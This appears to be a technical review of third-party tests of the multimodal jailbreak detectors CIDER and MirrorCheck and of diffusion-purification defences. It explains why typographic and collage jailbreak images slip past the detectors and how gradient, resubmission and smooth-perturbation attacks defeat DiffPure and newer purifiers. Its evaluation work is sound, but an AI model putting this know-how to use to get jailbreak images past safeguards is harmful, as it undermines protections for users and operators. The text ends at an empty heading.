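Since 2024, several research groups have tested CIDER and MirrorCheck on attacks that the detectors' developers didn't choose. CIDER stopped most optimised images in one test and hardly any in another. It usually stopped few structured images, except those from a collage attack called CS-DJ. MirrorCheck often performed close to chance.

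### Optimised images in MMJ-Bench

MMJ-Bench, published by Weng and colleagues in 2024, is the earliest comparison and shares two authors with CIDER. It paired *HarmBench* requests with optimised images, gave the pairs to six open models, and used a classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack images | Average, no defence | Average with CIDER | Worst model with CIDER |
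|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, limit 16/255 | 36.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Qi and colleagues, limit 64/255 | 36.6 | 12.0 | 30.6 |
| Qi and colleagues, no limit | 39.8 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| ImgJP | 42.1 | 2.7 | 5.6 |

CIDER was weakest against the images with the middle limit. On the larger version of MiniGPT-4, those images still succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the images with no limit. An attacker who can try several images could therefore have a much higher success rate than the average over all attacks.

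The results for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 seem inconsistent. With the 64/255 image, 18.1% of attacks got past CIDER and succeeded on LLaVA-1.6, but none succeeded on LLaVA-1.5. CIDER doesn't use the protected model to detect attacks, so it should have let the same inputs through to both, and 51% of these attacks succeeded on LLaVA-1.5 when it had no defence. CIDER also reduced LLaVA-1.6's score on the everyday questions in MM-Vet by 14%, compared with 38% for LLaVA-1.5. A more lenient threshold or different encoders for LLaVA-1.6 would explain both differences, but Weng and colleagues don't mention any such change.

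Safety fine-tuning stopped more attacks than CIDER and hurt MM-Vet scores less. VLGuard, the fine-tuning dataset from Zong and colleagues, lowered average attack success to between 2.3% and 3.6% on the four models that Weng and colleagues fine-tuned, compared with 2.8% to 9.1% for CIDER. Attack success was lower with VLGuard for every attack. CIDER lowered all four models' MM-Vet scores, while VLGuard slightly raised three and lowered MiniGPT-4's from 22.7 to 20.2.

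In MMJ-Bench, Weng and colleagues tested VLGuard on both optimised and structured images, but they tested only optimised images on CIDER, which they describe as a defence against optimised attacks. The benchmark therefore has no results for CIDER on FigStep, a structured-image attack that succeeded 25% of the time on the undefended models.

### Structured images on GPT-4o

In OmniSafeBench-MM (December 2025), Jia and colleagues tested CIDER in front of GPT-4o on four structured attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, addressed the request and gave a moderate amount of detail. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with the defences JailGuard and QGuard for comparison. QGuard screens the input by asking a model questions about it.

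| Attack | How it carries the request | No defence | CIDER | JailGuard | QGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Written in the picture | 9.67 | 9.20 | 9.13 | 2.60 |
| MML | Disguised in the picture, for the model to decode | 56.60 | 55.47 | 56.13 | 0.13 |
| HIMRD | Split between picture and text | 12.87 | 10.13 | 10.07 | 1.13 |
| CS-DJ | Scattered over a distracting collage | 23.00 | 3.20 | 3.13 | 18.67 |

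All these percentages are consistent with 1,500 prompts per attack. If so, CIDER prevented 7 of the 145 FigStep attacks that succeeded without it, 17 of 849 for MML, 41 of 193 for HIMRD and 297 of 345 for CS-DJ. A program that refused 5% of inputs at random would have prevented about 7 of the FigStep attacks and 42 of the MML attacks. GPT-4o's answers may also vary from one run to the next, so the FigStep and MML reductions could be due to chance.

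QGuard, another detector, stopped nearly every MML attack, which CIDER almost always missed. It stopped only about a fifth of the CS-DJ attacks.

### Why readable content survives denoising

A denoiser has to keep letters and objects intact, or it would ruin ordinary pictures. Structured attacks put the harmful request in those letters and objects.

The contrast between a black letter and a white page is much larger than an optimised change to the pixels. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, black and white differ by 2. If diffusion purification gives the picture a weight of 0.87 and the noise a weight of 0.5, the contrast is still about 1.7, more than three times the noise in a single pixel. Averaging over a block of 10 by 10 pixels inside a thick letter reduces the noise to 0.05, so the contrast is about 35 times the noise. An optimised change of 16/255 has a strength of only about 0.11 at the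 same noise level. The diffusion model was also trained on many pictures with sharp edges, which helps it redraw the letter.

CIDER's denoising leaves the writing in the picture, so the picture's embedding should hardly change, and CIDER measures little or no drop in similarity. Stronger denoising could erase the writing, but it would also erase text on receipts, road signs and homework.

CIDER has a second problem with these images, because it compares the picture with the user's text. In its developers' tests, that text was the harmful request itself, but in FigStep the text only asks the model to fill in a numbered list, and the harmful part is in the picture. Even if denoising removed some of the harmful writing, CIDER would measure the change in the picture's similarity to a harmless sentence.

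MirrorCheck relies on the caption being wrong. If a model captions a FigStep image correctly, for example as "a white page with a numbered list", the generator draws another page with a list. The two pictures may well look similar enough for the FigStep image to pass the check.

### Why was CS-DJ different?

CS-DJ pictures may really be fragile, because denoising could blur their many small parts together, especially if the denoiser first shrinks the picture. Some diffusion models trained on ImageNet work only at 256 by 256 pixels. At that size, letters from a typical FigStep image would still be about 27 pixels high. Zhang and colleagues built a similar collage for *Blind, Not Weak*, and its letters would shrink to about 5 pixels, too small to survive much noise. But CIDER's image encoder also shrinks pictures, to 336 by 336 pixels, and may be unable to read such small letters even before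 denoising, which would weaken this explanation.

JailGuard's results offer some support for fragility, since it also alters the image and performed almost the same as CIDER on CS-DJ. UniGuard, which purifies the input, reduced attack success to 3.53%, while Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard, which classify the content of the original input, left it above 21%.

Another possibility is that CIDER refuses almost any collage, harmful or not. A diffusion model might change a grid of unrelated pictures a lot just because such grids are unusual. Stopping CS-DJ would then be weak evidence that CIDER detects jailbreaks, because it would also refuse a page of holiday photos. Jia and colleagues don't report CIDER's threshold or how often it refused harmless inputs, so their results can't rule this out.

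The results for CIDER and JailGuard are also suspiciously close. They differ by less than 0.7 percentage points on all four attacks, although CIDER compares embeddings and JailGuard compares answers. Both methods might respond to the same property of the images, but a shared feature of the test, such as how the benchmark resized images or handled errors, could also explain the match.

Researchers could fill the CS-DJ layout with harmless questions and pictures, run these collages through CIDER, and count the refusals. If CIDER refused most of them, its success on CS-DJ would be due to blanket refusal. If it refused few, the next step would be to find which part of the harmful collage changes under denoising.

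### Requests drawn as images

In *Blind, Not Weak* (July 2026), Zhang and colleagues compared harmful and harmless images of the same kind. They turned 100 *HarmBench* requests into images in six ways, including a numbered list, a flowchart, pale grey text and partly covered text. When they set CIDER's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless requests drawn as images, it caught 1.0% of the attacks. Its AUROC was 0.515, and it could catch half the attacks only by flagging half the harmless images.

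These numbers are weak evidence of how CIDER performs as its developers designed it, because the version tested used the wrong embedding space and replaced the diffusion model with DnCNN. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the test after correcting the embedding space. They state that a faithful version might separate the images better, and they don't offer the result as evidence about the published method.

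Their collage result conflicts with OmniSafeBench-MM. The faulty detector almost never flagged the collages, and denoising moved more than 95% of them slightly closer to the user's text. But these collages showed typed questions on a white background, whereas CS-DJ spreads its content across retrieved photos. The two tests also used different denoisers, and one had a coding error, so the conflict doesn't show which result is wrong.

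Zhang and colleagues also measured the share of requests an attacker could get answered by choosing the best of eleven attacks for each one. The share was 89% without a defence, and CIDER didn't lower it at any threshold they considered usable. Even when CIDER blocked 9% of the attack inputs, the attacker could still get every affected request answered with another attack. Five of the eleven attacks used only text, which CIDER can't check, so this was a harder test than it was built for, but a real attacker could also use text-only attacks.

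### Scores against ordinary questions

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested MirrorCheck and CIDER with its diffusion denoiser. For each attack, they compared attacked inputs (400 for most attacks) with 400 ordinary questions about pictures from SEED-Bench, a benchmark of everyday visual tasks. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

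| Attack | CIDER: LLaVA-1.6 | CIDER: Qwen2.5-VL | CIDER: CogVLM | MirrorCheck: LLaVA-1.6 | MirrorCheck: Qwen2.5-VL | MirrorCheck: CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| JOOD | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| HADES | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| UMK | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

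MML disguises the request inside the picture. JOOD transforms the input into an unfamiliar form, and HADES combines harmful pictures with pixel changes. UMK optimises both the image and text placed before the request.

CIDER detected JOOD fairly well but did worse than chance on most of the optimised images, even though it was designed for those attacks. The table therefore doesn't show a clear divide between structured and optimised images.

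This is probably partly because ordinary questions match their pictures closely, so denoising can greatly reduce the similarity between them. If harmless inputs typically have larger drops than attacks, the AUROC falls below 0.5. Replacing the SEED-Bench questions with harder ones from MM-Vet v2 lowered CIDER's average further, from 0.62 to 0.49 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.45 to 0.39 on LLaVA-1.6.

CIDER's performance may also depend on the choice of encoder. Liang and colleagues used a fixed set of HADES images, so a detector that ignores the protected model should have had the same score for all three models. CIDER's score ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. Liang and colleagues may have used each model's own encoders, in which case the choice of encoder affects CIDER more than its developers' tests suggested.

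MirrorCheck's best result was 0.93, against Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-1.6. MirrorCheck works only when an attack makes the model's captions inaccurate, which this one may have done to LLaVA. Against the same attack on Qwen2.5-VL, MirrorCheck scored 0.36, perhaps because the captions stayed accurate.

Few of these scores would be useful in practice. At a false positive rate of 1%, CIDER caught an average of 2.4% of attacks on LLaVA-1.6, 4.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 1.3% on CogVLM. MirrorCheck caught an average of 1.8%, 0.8% and 0.4% on the same models. Even where MirrorCheck's AUROC was 0.93, it caught only 8.3% of attacks. Liang and colleagues also tried a more lenient threshold, chosen to flag 10% of harmless inputs from a separate collection. With that threshold, CIDER still caught none of the attacks from MML, UMK or Qi and colleagues on LLaVA-1.6.

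Zhang and colleagues, who developed the detector MTK, got somewhat better scores for both detectors on three collections of mostly structured attacks, using harmless inputs from MM-Vet.

| Detector and model | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, either model | 0.673 | 0.685 | 0.607 |
| MirrorCheck, LLaVA-1.6 | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.611 |
| MirrorCheck, Qwen-VL | 0.781 | 0.716 | 0.628 |

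FigImg consists of harmful text rendered as images, and the other two collections mix such text with generated pictures. So both detectors can detect at least some structured images. But they could be responding to how different these images look from the many ordinary photos in MM-Vet. A test with harmless typed pages would show whether the detectors respond to the harmful content or to the format.

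The MTK study included harmless requests that look dangerous, and both detectors raised many false alarms on them. CIDER flagged 12.4% of these requests, while MirrorCheck flagged 21.0% with LLaVA and 18.3% with Qwen-VL. In the same test, 12.9% of CIDER's alarms were real attacks. Assuming the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, as the study's other tests did, CIDER caught about 2% of the attacks and was roughly seven times as likely to flag a harmless request as an attack.

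Both groups were promoting their own detectors, which ranked first in their comparisons, so they had less reason to tune CIDER and MirrorCheck carefully. Their detectors also use the protected model's internal activations, which a company often can't access in someone else's model. Still, the two groups worked separately, and neither found a setting in which CIDER was reliable across attacks.

### Who stopped the attack?

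A low attack success rate doesn't show that the detector worked, because the model might have refused by itself or misunderstood the picture. In the OmniSafeBench-MM tests with CIDER in place, FigStep attacks succeeded 9.20% of the time and MML attacks 55.47%. CIDER barely changed either rate. GPT-4o already resisted about 90% of the FigStep attacks without it.

Weng and colleagues found that weak models can look safe because they misinterpret the attack. InstructBLIP often just repeated the text in a FigStep picture. MiniGPT-4 responded as if the user had asked it to generate an image, with an apology that it couldn't. FigStep succeeded on only 14% of attempts with InstructBLIP and 6% with MiniGPT-4, but a more capable version of either model could be easier to jailbreak.

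The clearest way to tell whether the detector or the model stopped an input is to record the detector's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Zhang and colleagues did this for other guards in *Blind, Not Weak*, but not for CIDER or MirrorCheck.

Those guards returned a fixed refusal message, so the researchers could count exactly how many requests they blocked. Guards that read only text blocked none of the requests drawn as images, so any refusals came from the model. On harmless but sensitive requests, the model InternVL3 refused 59.8% with no guard and 59.3% with Llama Guard 3 in front of it. Someone who saw only the second figure might blame the guard for refusals the model would have made anyway.

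Subtracting the two totals doesn't give the guard's contribution either, because a guard also blocks requests the model would have refused. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 attacks by itself, and a guard blocks 50 of those 60 and no others. The guard then accounts for 50 of the refusals but prevents no additional harm, and the total stays at 60. A useful test of CIDER would therefore report how many inputs it flagged and how many of those would have succeeded without it. Neither MMJ-Bench nor OmniSafeBench-MM reports these numbers for CIDER.

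The scoring method can also distort the result. When InstructBLIP repeats a harmful request without answering it, a program that looks only for stock refusal phrases counts the attack as a success. Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge to count such replies as failures. Judges that don't rely on keywords also disagree, most of all about structured images. Across Weng and colleagues' six undefended models, the structured-image attack FigStep had a success rate of 51.7% when scored by GPT-4 and 25.1% when scored by the *HarmBench* classifier. For ImgJP, the rates were 46.1% and 42.1%. Weng and colleagues suggest that models often describe the harmful content of a structured image without carrying out the request, which GPT-4 counts as harmful and the classifier may not.

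## Why did diffusion purification look robust, and what did careful testing find?

Researchers have tested diffusion purification much more thoroughly on image classifiers than on multimodal models. They can check whether an attack changed a classifier's label without having to judge whether an answer is harmful. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, scored about 71% in its developers' 2022 tests. The most effective later attacks with the same limit on pixel changes reduced this to between 10% and 48%, depending on the attack and on what counted as a success.

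### The original claim

Nie and colleagues argued that DiffPure's diffusion model returns a noisy, attacked picture to the distribution of natural pictures, so a classifier that does well on natural pictures should also do well on the result.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a formula for the ideal case. If a perfect purifier receives picture x, the probability that it returns picture y is proportional to

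p(y) · exp(−α‖y − x‖² / (2(1 − α)))

Here p(y) is the likelihood of y as a natural picture, and α is the factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as the purifier adds more noise. The exponential shrinks as y gets further from x. A perfect purifier therefore tends to return pictures that are both natural and close to its input, and it almost never returns a pixel pattern that doesn't occur in nature. But a natural-looking picture that the classifier misclassifies might still lie close to x. A real diffusion model also only approximates p, and an attacker can look for its mistakes.

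Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes. They used AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, and let it change each colour value by at most 8/255. They averaged the attacker's gradients over 20 random purifications. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable classifier from adversarial training, or training on attacked pictures.

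DiffPure's lead over adversarial training was larger on attacks that the training hadn't covered. One classifier trained against attacks that limit the change to each colour value scored 49.0% on those attacks, 19.2% on attacks that limit the overall size of the change, and 4.8% on attacks that shift pixels around. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the same three attacks, without retraining the classifier.

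When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic but kept the same diffusion model, accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly and robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as a sign that randomness strengthens the defence, but randomness could also have weakened their attack. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later reported a similar comparison using a stronger attack. Random denoising scored 45.83% and a deterministic version 41.21%, a gap of less than 5 points, compared with about 31 in the earlier test.

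### Why the first attacks were too weak

DiffPure runs its network about 100 times on each CIFAR-10 picture, which adds up to thousands of layers (Kang, Song and Li, 2023, *DiffAttack*). An attacker who directly computes gradients through all of them runs out of memory. The gradients can also shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

Researchers therefore used substitutes. The crudest one treats the purifier as if it returned the picture unchanged, and DiffPure scored 81.40% against this kind of attack. Nie and colleagues' main test used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backward along the purifier's path. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how precisely the computer solves the equation.

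In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shortened purifier that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps. These gradients were also approximate, but they made the attack much more effective. DiffPure scored 74.38% against a standard gradient attack with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the shortened purifier. GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoising towards its input, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

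The measured robustness also depended on the attack. With the shortened purifier, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under the simpler attack. AutoAttack had become the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, which give the same answer every time, and it was less suited to a defence that behaves differently on each run.

Kang and colleagues got nearly the same figure with a different method, reducing DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%. They solved the memory problem by saving only the image after each step and recomputing everything else when needed. They also gave the attack a second objective that applied to the intermediate images. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy under attack for three classifiers fell from 41–44% to 28–33%.

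Li and colleagues got their 45.83% with 200 attack steps and 20 purifications per step. Doubling either number changed the result by less than half a percentage point. Three groups using different methods got about 46%, so this is a fairly reliable estimate of how often DiffPure withstands this kind of attack when it purifies each finished picture once.

Programming errors can make gradients wrong even when the method should give exact ones. Kassis and colleagues found that some programs rounded the time steps slightly differently in the forward and backward passes. For one test picture, the resulting error grew with the length of the purification and was as large as the gradient at DiffPure's usual setting. Many tests also averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 random purifications, although it kept getting steadier up to about 64. Yiming Liu and colleagues had reported 62.11% for DiffPure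 with supposedly exact gradients. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05% in a comparable test, with only ten attack steps.

### Judging an attack by one purification

All the scores so far come from purifying each finished picture once. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so the classifier may label the same attacked picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Kassis and colleagues call testing each picture with a single run statistically invalid. That seems too strong, because the average over hundreds of pictures is a fair estimate of how often a single submission succeeds. But it is little help in estimating the success of an attacker who can submit the same picture again.

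Suppose each purification of a picture has a 10% chance of ending in a wrong label. The chance that ten tries all end in the right label is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success. A defender could instead purify the picture eleven times and use the most common answer. For a majority of the labels to be wrong, at least six of the eleven purifications have to fail:

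Σ C(11, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k purifications fail. The total is about 0.03%. These calculations assume the failures are independent, which is accurate for a fixed picture because the purifier draws new noise each time.

| Chance that one purification fails | At least one failure in ten | Majority of eleven fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Almost 0% |
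| 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 97% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 75% |

Voting helps the defender as long as each purification is more likely to succeed than fail. Once an attacker pushes the failure rate above 50%, voting makes a wrong answer more likely.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the risk that attackers resubmit an image, and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. Ten tries might represent a login system that blocks an attacker after ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues add that a spam or phishing filter may not limit attempts.

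Wang and colleagues also argued that averaging over all purifications gives the attacker poor gradients, because different purifications can require different changes. Their attack concentrates on the most vulnerable purifications. In figures Kassis and colleagues quote from them, it brought DiffPure down to 22.66% with ten tries, compared with 36.91% for a standard attack.

Kassis and colleagues then repeated these attacks with corrected gradients, using 256 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy in percent. Without an attack, its accuracy was 89.06% with one purification and 91.02% with a vote over ten purifications.

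| Attack | All ten purifications must succeed | Majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier treated as returning the picture unchanged | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| Standard attack, corrected gradients | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| DiffAttack, corrected gradients | 15.63 | 39.45 |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.16 | 38.28 |

The drop from 46% to 17.19% is partly due to stricter scoring, so it overstates how much the attack improved. Kassis and colleagues checked ten purifications at every attack step, for up to 100 steps, so the attack had up to 1,000 chances to succeed with slightly different pictures. A picture that failed once during this search might well not fail if submitted to a real service. They also don't report how many clean pictures would fail at least once in ten tries.

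Another of their tests is closer to real resubmission. They finished the attack, purified the resulting picture 20 times, and counted the attack as successful if any purified copy was misclassified. DiffPure scored 35.16% with the same classifier, although this attack ran for only 20 steps.

The majority-vote score of 39.45% is easier to interpret because there is a matching score for clean pictures. It means the attack defeated the vote on more than half of the pictures that DiffPure would otherwise have classified correctly. With 256 pictures, the margin of error is about six percentage points. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and a vote of eight, the standard attack reduced DiffPure's score from 77% to between 30% and 33%.

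Taking a majority vote over more purifications helps somewhat. With 128 purifications, the majority-vote score on CIFAR-10 rose to 47.72%, even though the attacker also used more purifications to compute gradients. If each purification of a picture fails 40% of the time, the majority vote is wrong about 25% of the time with 11 purifications and about 2% of the time with 101. Requiring all 128 purifications to succeed gave a score of 17.58%, almost the same as with ten purifications, so about one picture in six resisted the attack very consistently.

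Voting over several purified copies of an image takes longer than purifying it once, but the time grows more slowly than the number of copies. On a data-centre graphics card, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds for one copy and 6.5 seconds for ten copies in parallel. An ImageNet image took about 7 seconds for one copy and 25 seconds for eight.

The special features of DiffAttack and DiffHammer made little difference to the vote on CIFAR-10. DiffHammer beat the standard attack by three pictures out of 256. It did worse against GDMP, leaving 25.39% of pictures correctly classified, compared with 16.80% for the standard attack. When a single failed purification was enough for the attack to succeed, DiffHammer led by 18 pictures on DiffPure, which Kassis and colleagues attribute to chance. That lead is rather large to dismiss, and an attack that concentrates on the weakest purifications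 should do best under this rule.

### What the theorem in DiffBreak establishes

Kassis and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a standard attack can work without special features. Write Q(x) for the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label after DiffPure purifies picture x. The purifier can take many random paths from x to a finished picture y, and Q averages over all of them:

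Q(x) = ∫ W(y) · P(path | x) d(path)

W(y) is the probability that the classifier mislabels y. Once the purifier has produced y, this probability no longer depends on x. An attacker who changes x can therefore raise Q only by making the purifier more likely to follow paths that end in mislabelled pictures.

According to the theorem, the standard attack estimates the gradient of Q by averaging gradients over many random purifications. It therefore pushes the diffusion model towards producing pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Kassis and colleagues describe this as the attacker optimising the model's parameters, but the trained weights stay the same and only the model's behaviour on the altered picture changes.

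The proof assumes the functions are smooth enough to move the derivative inside the integral. It also requires accurate gradients and enough random purifications for a reliable average. In practice, the attacker must have working copies of the purifier and the classifier.

The theorem undermines the idea that a purifier is a fixed filter that an attacker can only try to evade, but it doesn't establish how much the attacker can influence the purifier with a small change. It would hold even for a purifier that ignored its input and returned a random natural picture, although the gradient would then be zero and the attacker would have no influence. The case that DiffPure is weak therefore rests on the experiments.

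### Smooth changes defeat the vote

With voting, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 39% to 48% against attacks that limit the change to each colour value. Kassis and colleagues removed nearly all of that accuracy by using smooth changes, which alter neighbouring pixels in similar ways. Standard attacks often change neighbouring pixels quite differently, and DiffPure's noise masks such fine patterns well. Smooth changes survive because the noise averages out over many pixels.

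They limited these attacks by perceptual similarity instead of colour value. A neural network estimated how different the original and altered pictures would look to a person, and the estimate could not exceed 0.05, a threshold from earlier research. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy in percent under a majority vote over 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

| Pictures and classifier | No attack | Smooth changes |
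|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.19 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19 | 3.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.54 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34 | 0.00 |

An adversarially trained classifier didn't help. Together with DiffPure, it scored 0.78% on CIFAR-10.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 39.45%, because the attacker had no limit on individual colour values. How much they matter depends on whether people would notice the changes. To judge this, Kassis and colleagues rely on the threshold and sample pictures, and they didn't ask people to compare the originals with the attacked versions. They rejected an older pixel-shifting attack that also defeated every system they tried, because it visibly spoiled ImageNet pictures.

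### What a careful test costs

Early tests were weak partly because strong ones are slow. In Kassis and colleagues' experiments, one attack step with ten purifications of a CIFAR-10 picture took about 17 seconds. A full attack of 100 steps would take 28 minutes, and attacking 256 pictures would take five days on one graphics card. On ImageNet, eight purifications took about 75 seconds and each attack step used 16, so a full attack would take about four hours per picture and 44 days for 256. The actual tests were shorter because each attack stopped once it succeeded, but the researchers still cite the amount of computation as their reason for not reporting error bars.

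An attacker also has to do this computation, which requires a copy of the purifier. DiffPure holds up much better against an attacker without the computing power or the copy. Li and colleagues used photos of house numbers to test three attacks in which the attacker can only submit pictures and observe the results. These attacks reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 98% to between 9% and 17%. The best adversarially trained classifier kept 67% to 80% accuracy, and DiffPure kept 92% to 93%. DiffPure also scored 91.49% on pictures the researchers had optimised against the undefended classifier.

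These results don't cover an attacker who develops images using a copy of a service's purifier and then submits them to that service. Since DiffPure can use publicly available diffusion models, such a copy may be easy to get. Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could keep part of the process private to make gradients from a copy less useful. They warn that this would have to do more than hide the gradients, because defences that only hid gradients have failed before.

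### What robustness remains, and why

Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that purification doesn't bring attacked pictures closer to the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64, and a deterministic version increased it to 2.81. The purified pictures were also less similar to the originals on a measure of visual structure, so the increase wasn't just harmless shifts in pixel values.

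Liu and Wei's explanation is that purification compresses differences between similar pictures. They took slight variations of one picture, which lay at a typical distance of 1.00 from their centre. Purifying them all with the same random noise reduced that distance to 0.24, while using different noise for each increased it to 3.28. DiffPure therefore moves a picture a long way, but with the same noise it moves an attacked picture and its clean original to almost the same place. They also found that stronger compression went with greater robustness.

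They divide DiffPure's measured robustness into the part that remains when the attacker knows the noise and the part that depends on the attacker not knowing it. They cite a test by Yiming Liu and colleagues in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% once the attacker knew the noise. The usual figure is 46%, so about 30 points seem to depend on the noise being unpredictable.

Researchers disagree about whether those 30 points should count. Liu and Wei attribute them to attackers getting poor gradients, and reserve "bona fide" for robustness that survives when the attacker knows the noise. But a service can draw new noise for each picture and keep it secret. An attacker then needs one change that works for many different draws, which may be much harder to find than a separate change for each. The secret noise does protect against a single submission, but the protection weakens if the attacker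 can keep trying. A majority vote tests this protection better because the defender can still use randomness, but the attacker can't succeed through one lucky draw.

### Newer purifiers and their tests

MimicDiffusion, presented in 2024, generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the incoming picture only to guide the process. In its original evaluation, it appeared to resist attacks well, with robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% for two CIFAR-10 classifiers. But the guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software leaves out by default. When Kassis and colleagues restored it, the scores fell to 25.78% and 27.73% under a majority vote of 128, well below DiffPure's 47.72%.

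DiffPure's diffusion model was trained on clean pictures with added noise, but in use it receives attacked pictures with added noise. To address this weakness, Li and colleagues created ADBM by fine-tuning the model to turn noisy attacked pictures back into clean ones, which took about a tenth as many steps as the original training. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, that they measured on CIFAR-10 for ADBM, DiffPure and an adversarially trained classifier.

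| Defence | Limit on each colour value | Limit on the sum of all changes | Limit on the overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

Adversarial training and ADBM both use attacks that limit the change to each colour value, while DiffPure is trained without attacks. Adversarial training was clearly the best defence against that type of attack, but far worse than either purifier against the other two. ADBM scored 2.5 to 5.5 points higher than DiffPure, with an uncertainty of about 2 points on most scores. The test was strong, with full gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 purifications per step. However, the main results don't include repeated submissions, a majority vote or smooth changes like those in *DiffBreak*.

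Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report much higher scores. Their purifier, released in May 2026, adjusts the incoming picture in several small steps. At each step, it denoises one version of the picture with a lot of added noise and another with only a little. The first result, c, keeps the broad structure, and the second, f, keeps more detail. TARO then moves the picture towards

c + γ(f − c)

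where γ sets how strongly to restore the detail. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 in c and 0.60 in f, a γ of 1.5 gives a target of 0.65, which exaggerates the difference.

The basic version, TARO-2, scored 88.27% on CIFAR-10 in the main test, but the attack ran for only 20 steps and approximated the gradient through the purifier with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas used full gradients, TARO-2 scored 71.09% on 128 pictures. Even the lower score may be too high, because the second test used a version of AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found to be the weaker choice against DiffPure.

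Another version, TARO-2-AA, adds a model trained on examples of attacks. It scored 87.50% against an attack using full gradients. On 64 pictures with the kind of smooth changes that defeat DiffPure, it scored 90.10%, while a version of DiffPure scored 0%. TARO-2-AA's accuracy on clean pictures was about 93%, so the smooth changes lowered it by only about 3 percentage points.

That could mean TARO-2-AA is a real improvement, or that the attacker's gradients were faulty again. Wesego and Rooshenas found faulty gradients in the test of CLIPure, another purifier that adjusts pictures step by step. Its two versions had originally scored 91.1% and 88.0%, but that test left out the same kind of second-order gradient as MimicDiffusion's. Both scores fell to 0% when Wesego and Rooshenas put it back. They clearly know about this problem, but their description of the smooth-change test doesn't mention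 full gradients. A test by another group, with full gradients and more pictures, would be much better evidence.

### Guarantees from certified smoothing

Certified smoothing avoids the question of whether the attacker was good enough. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each one and uses the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the right label comes up with probability p, which must be above one half, then no change smaller than

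σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change and Φ⁻¹ have the same meanings as in DiffCAP's guarantee. The smoothing guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses. A diffusion model can help by denoising each copy before the classifier sees it, which raises p.

The guaranteed size is usually small. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.25 and a p of 0.9 give a guaranteed size of 0.32. An attack that changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has a size of 1.74, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Covering it with a σ of 1 would require the right label about 96% of the time, even though the noise would typically be as large as the difference between black and white.

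The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If all ten copies get the right label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.501, and the guaranteed size is almost zero. If all of a thousand copies do, the bound rises to 0.993, which gives a guaranteed size of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. Kassis and colleagues consider this too much computation for practical use, since it takes thousands of samples per picture. They also point out that a change can be larger than the guaranteed size and still be hard to see.

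## Do these failures carry over to jailbreak detectors?

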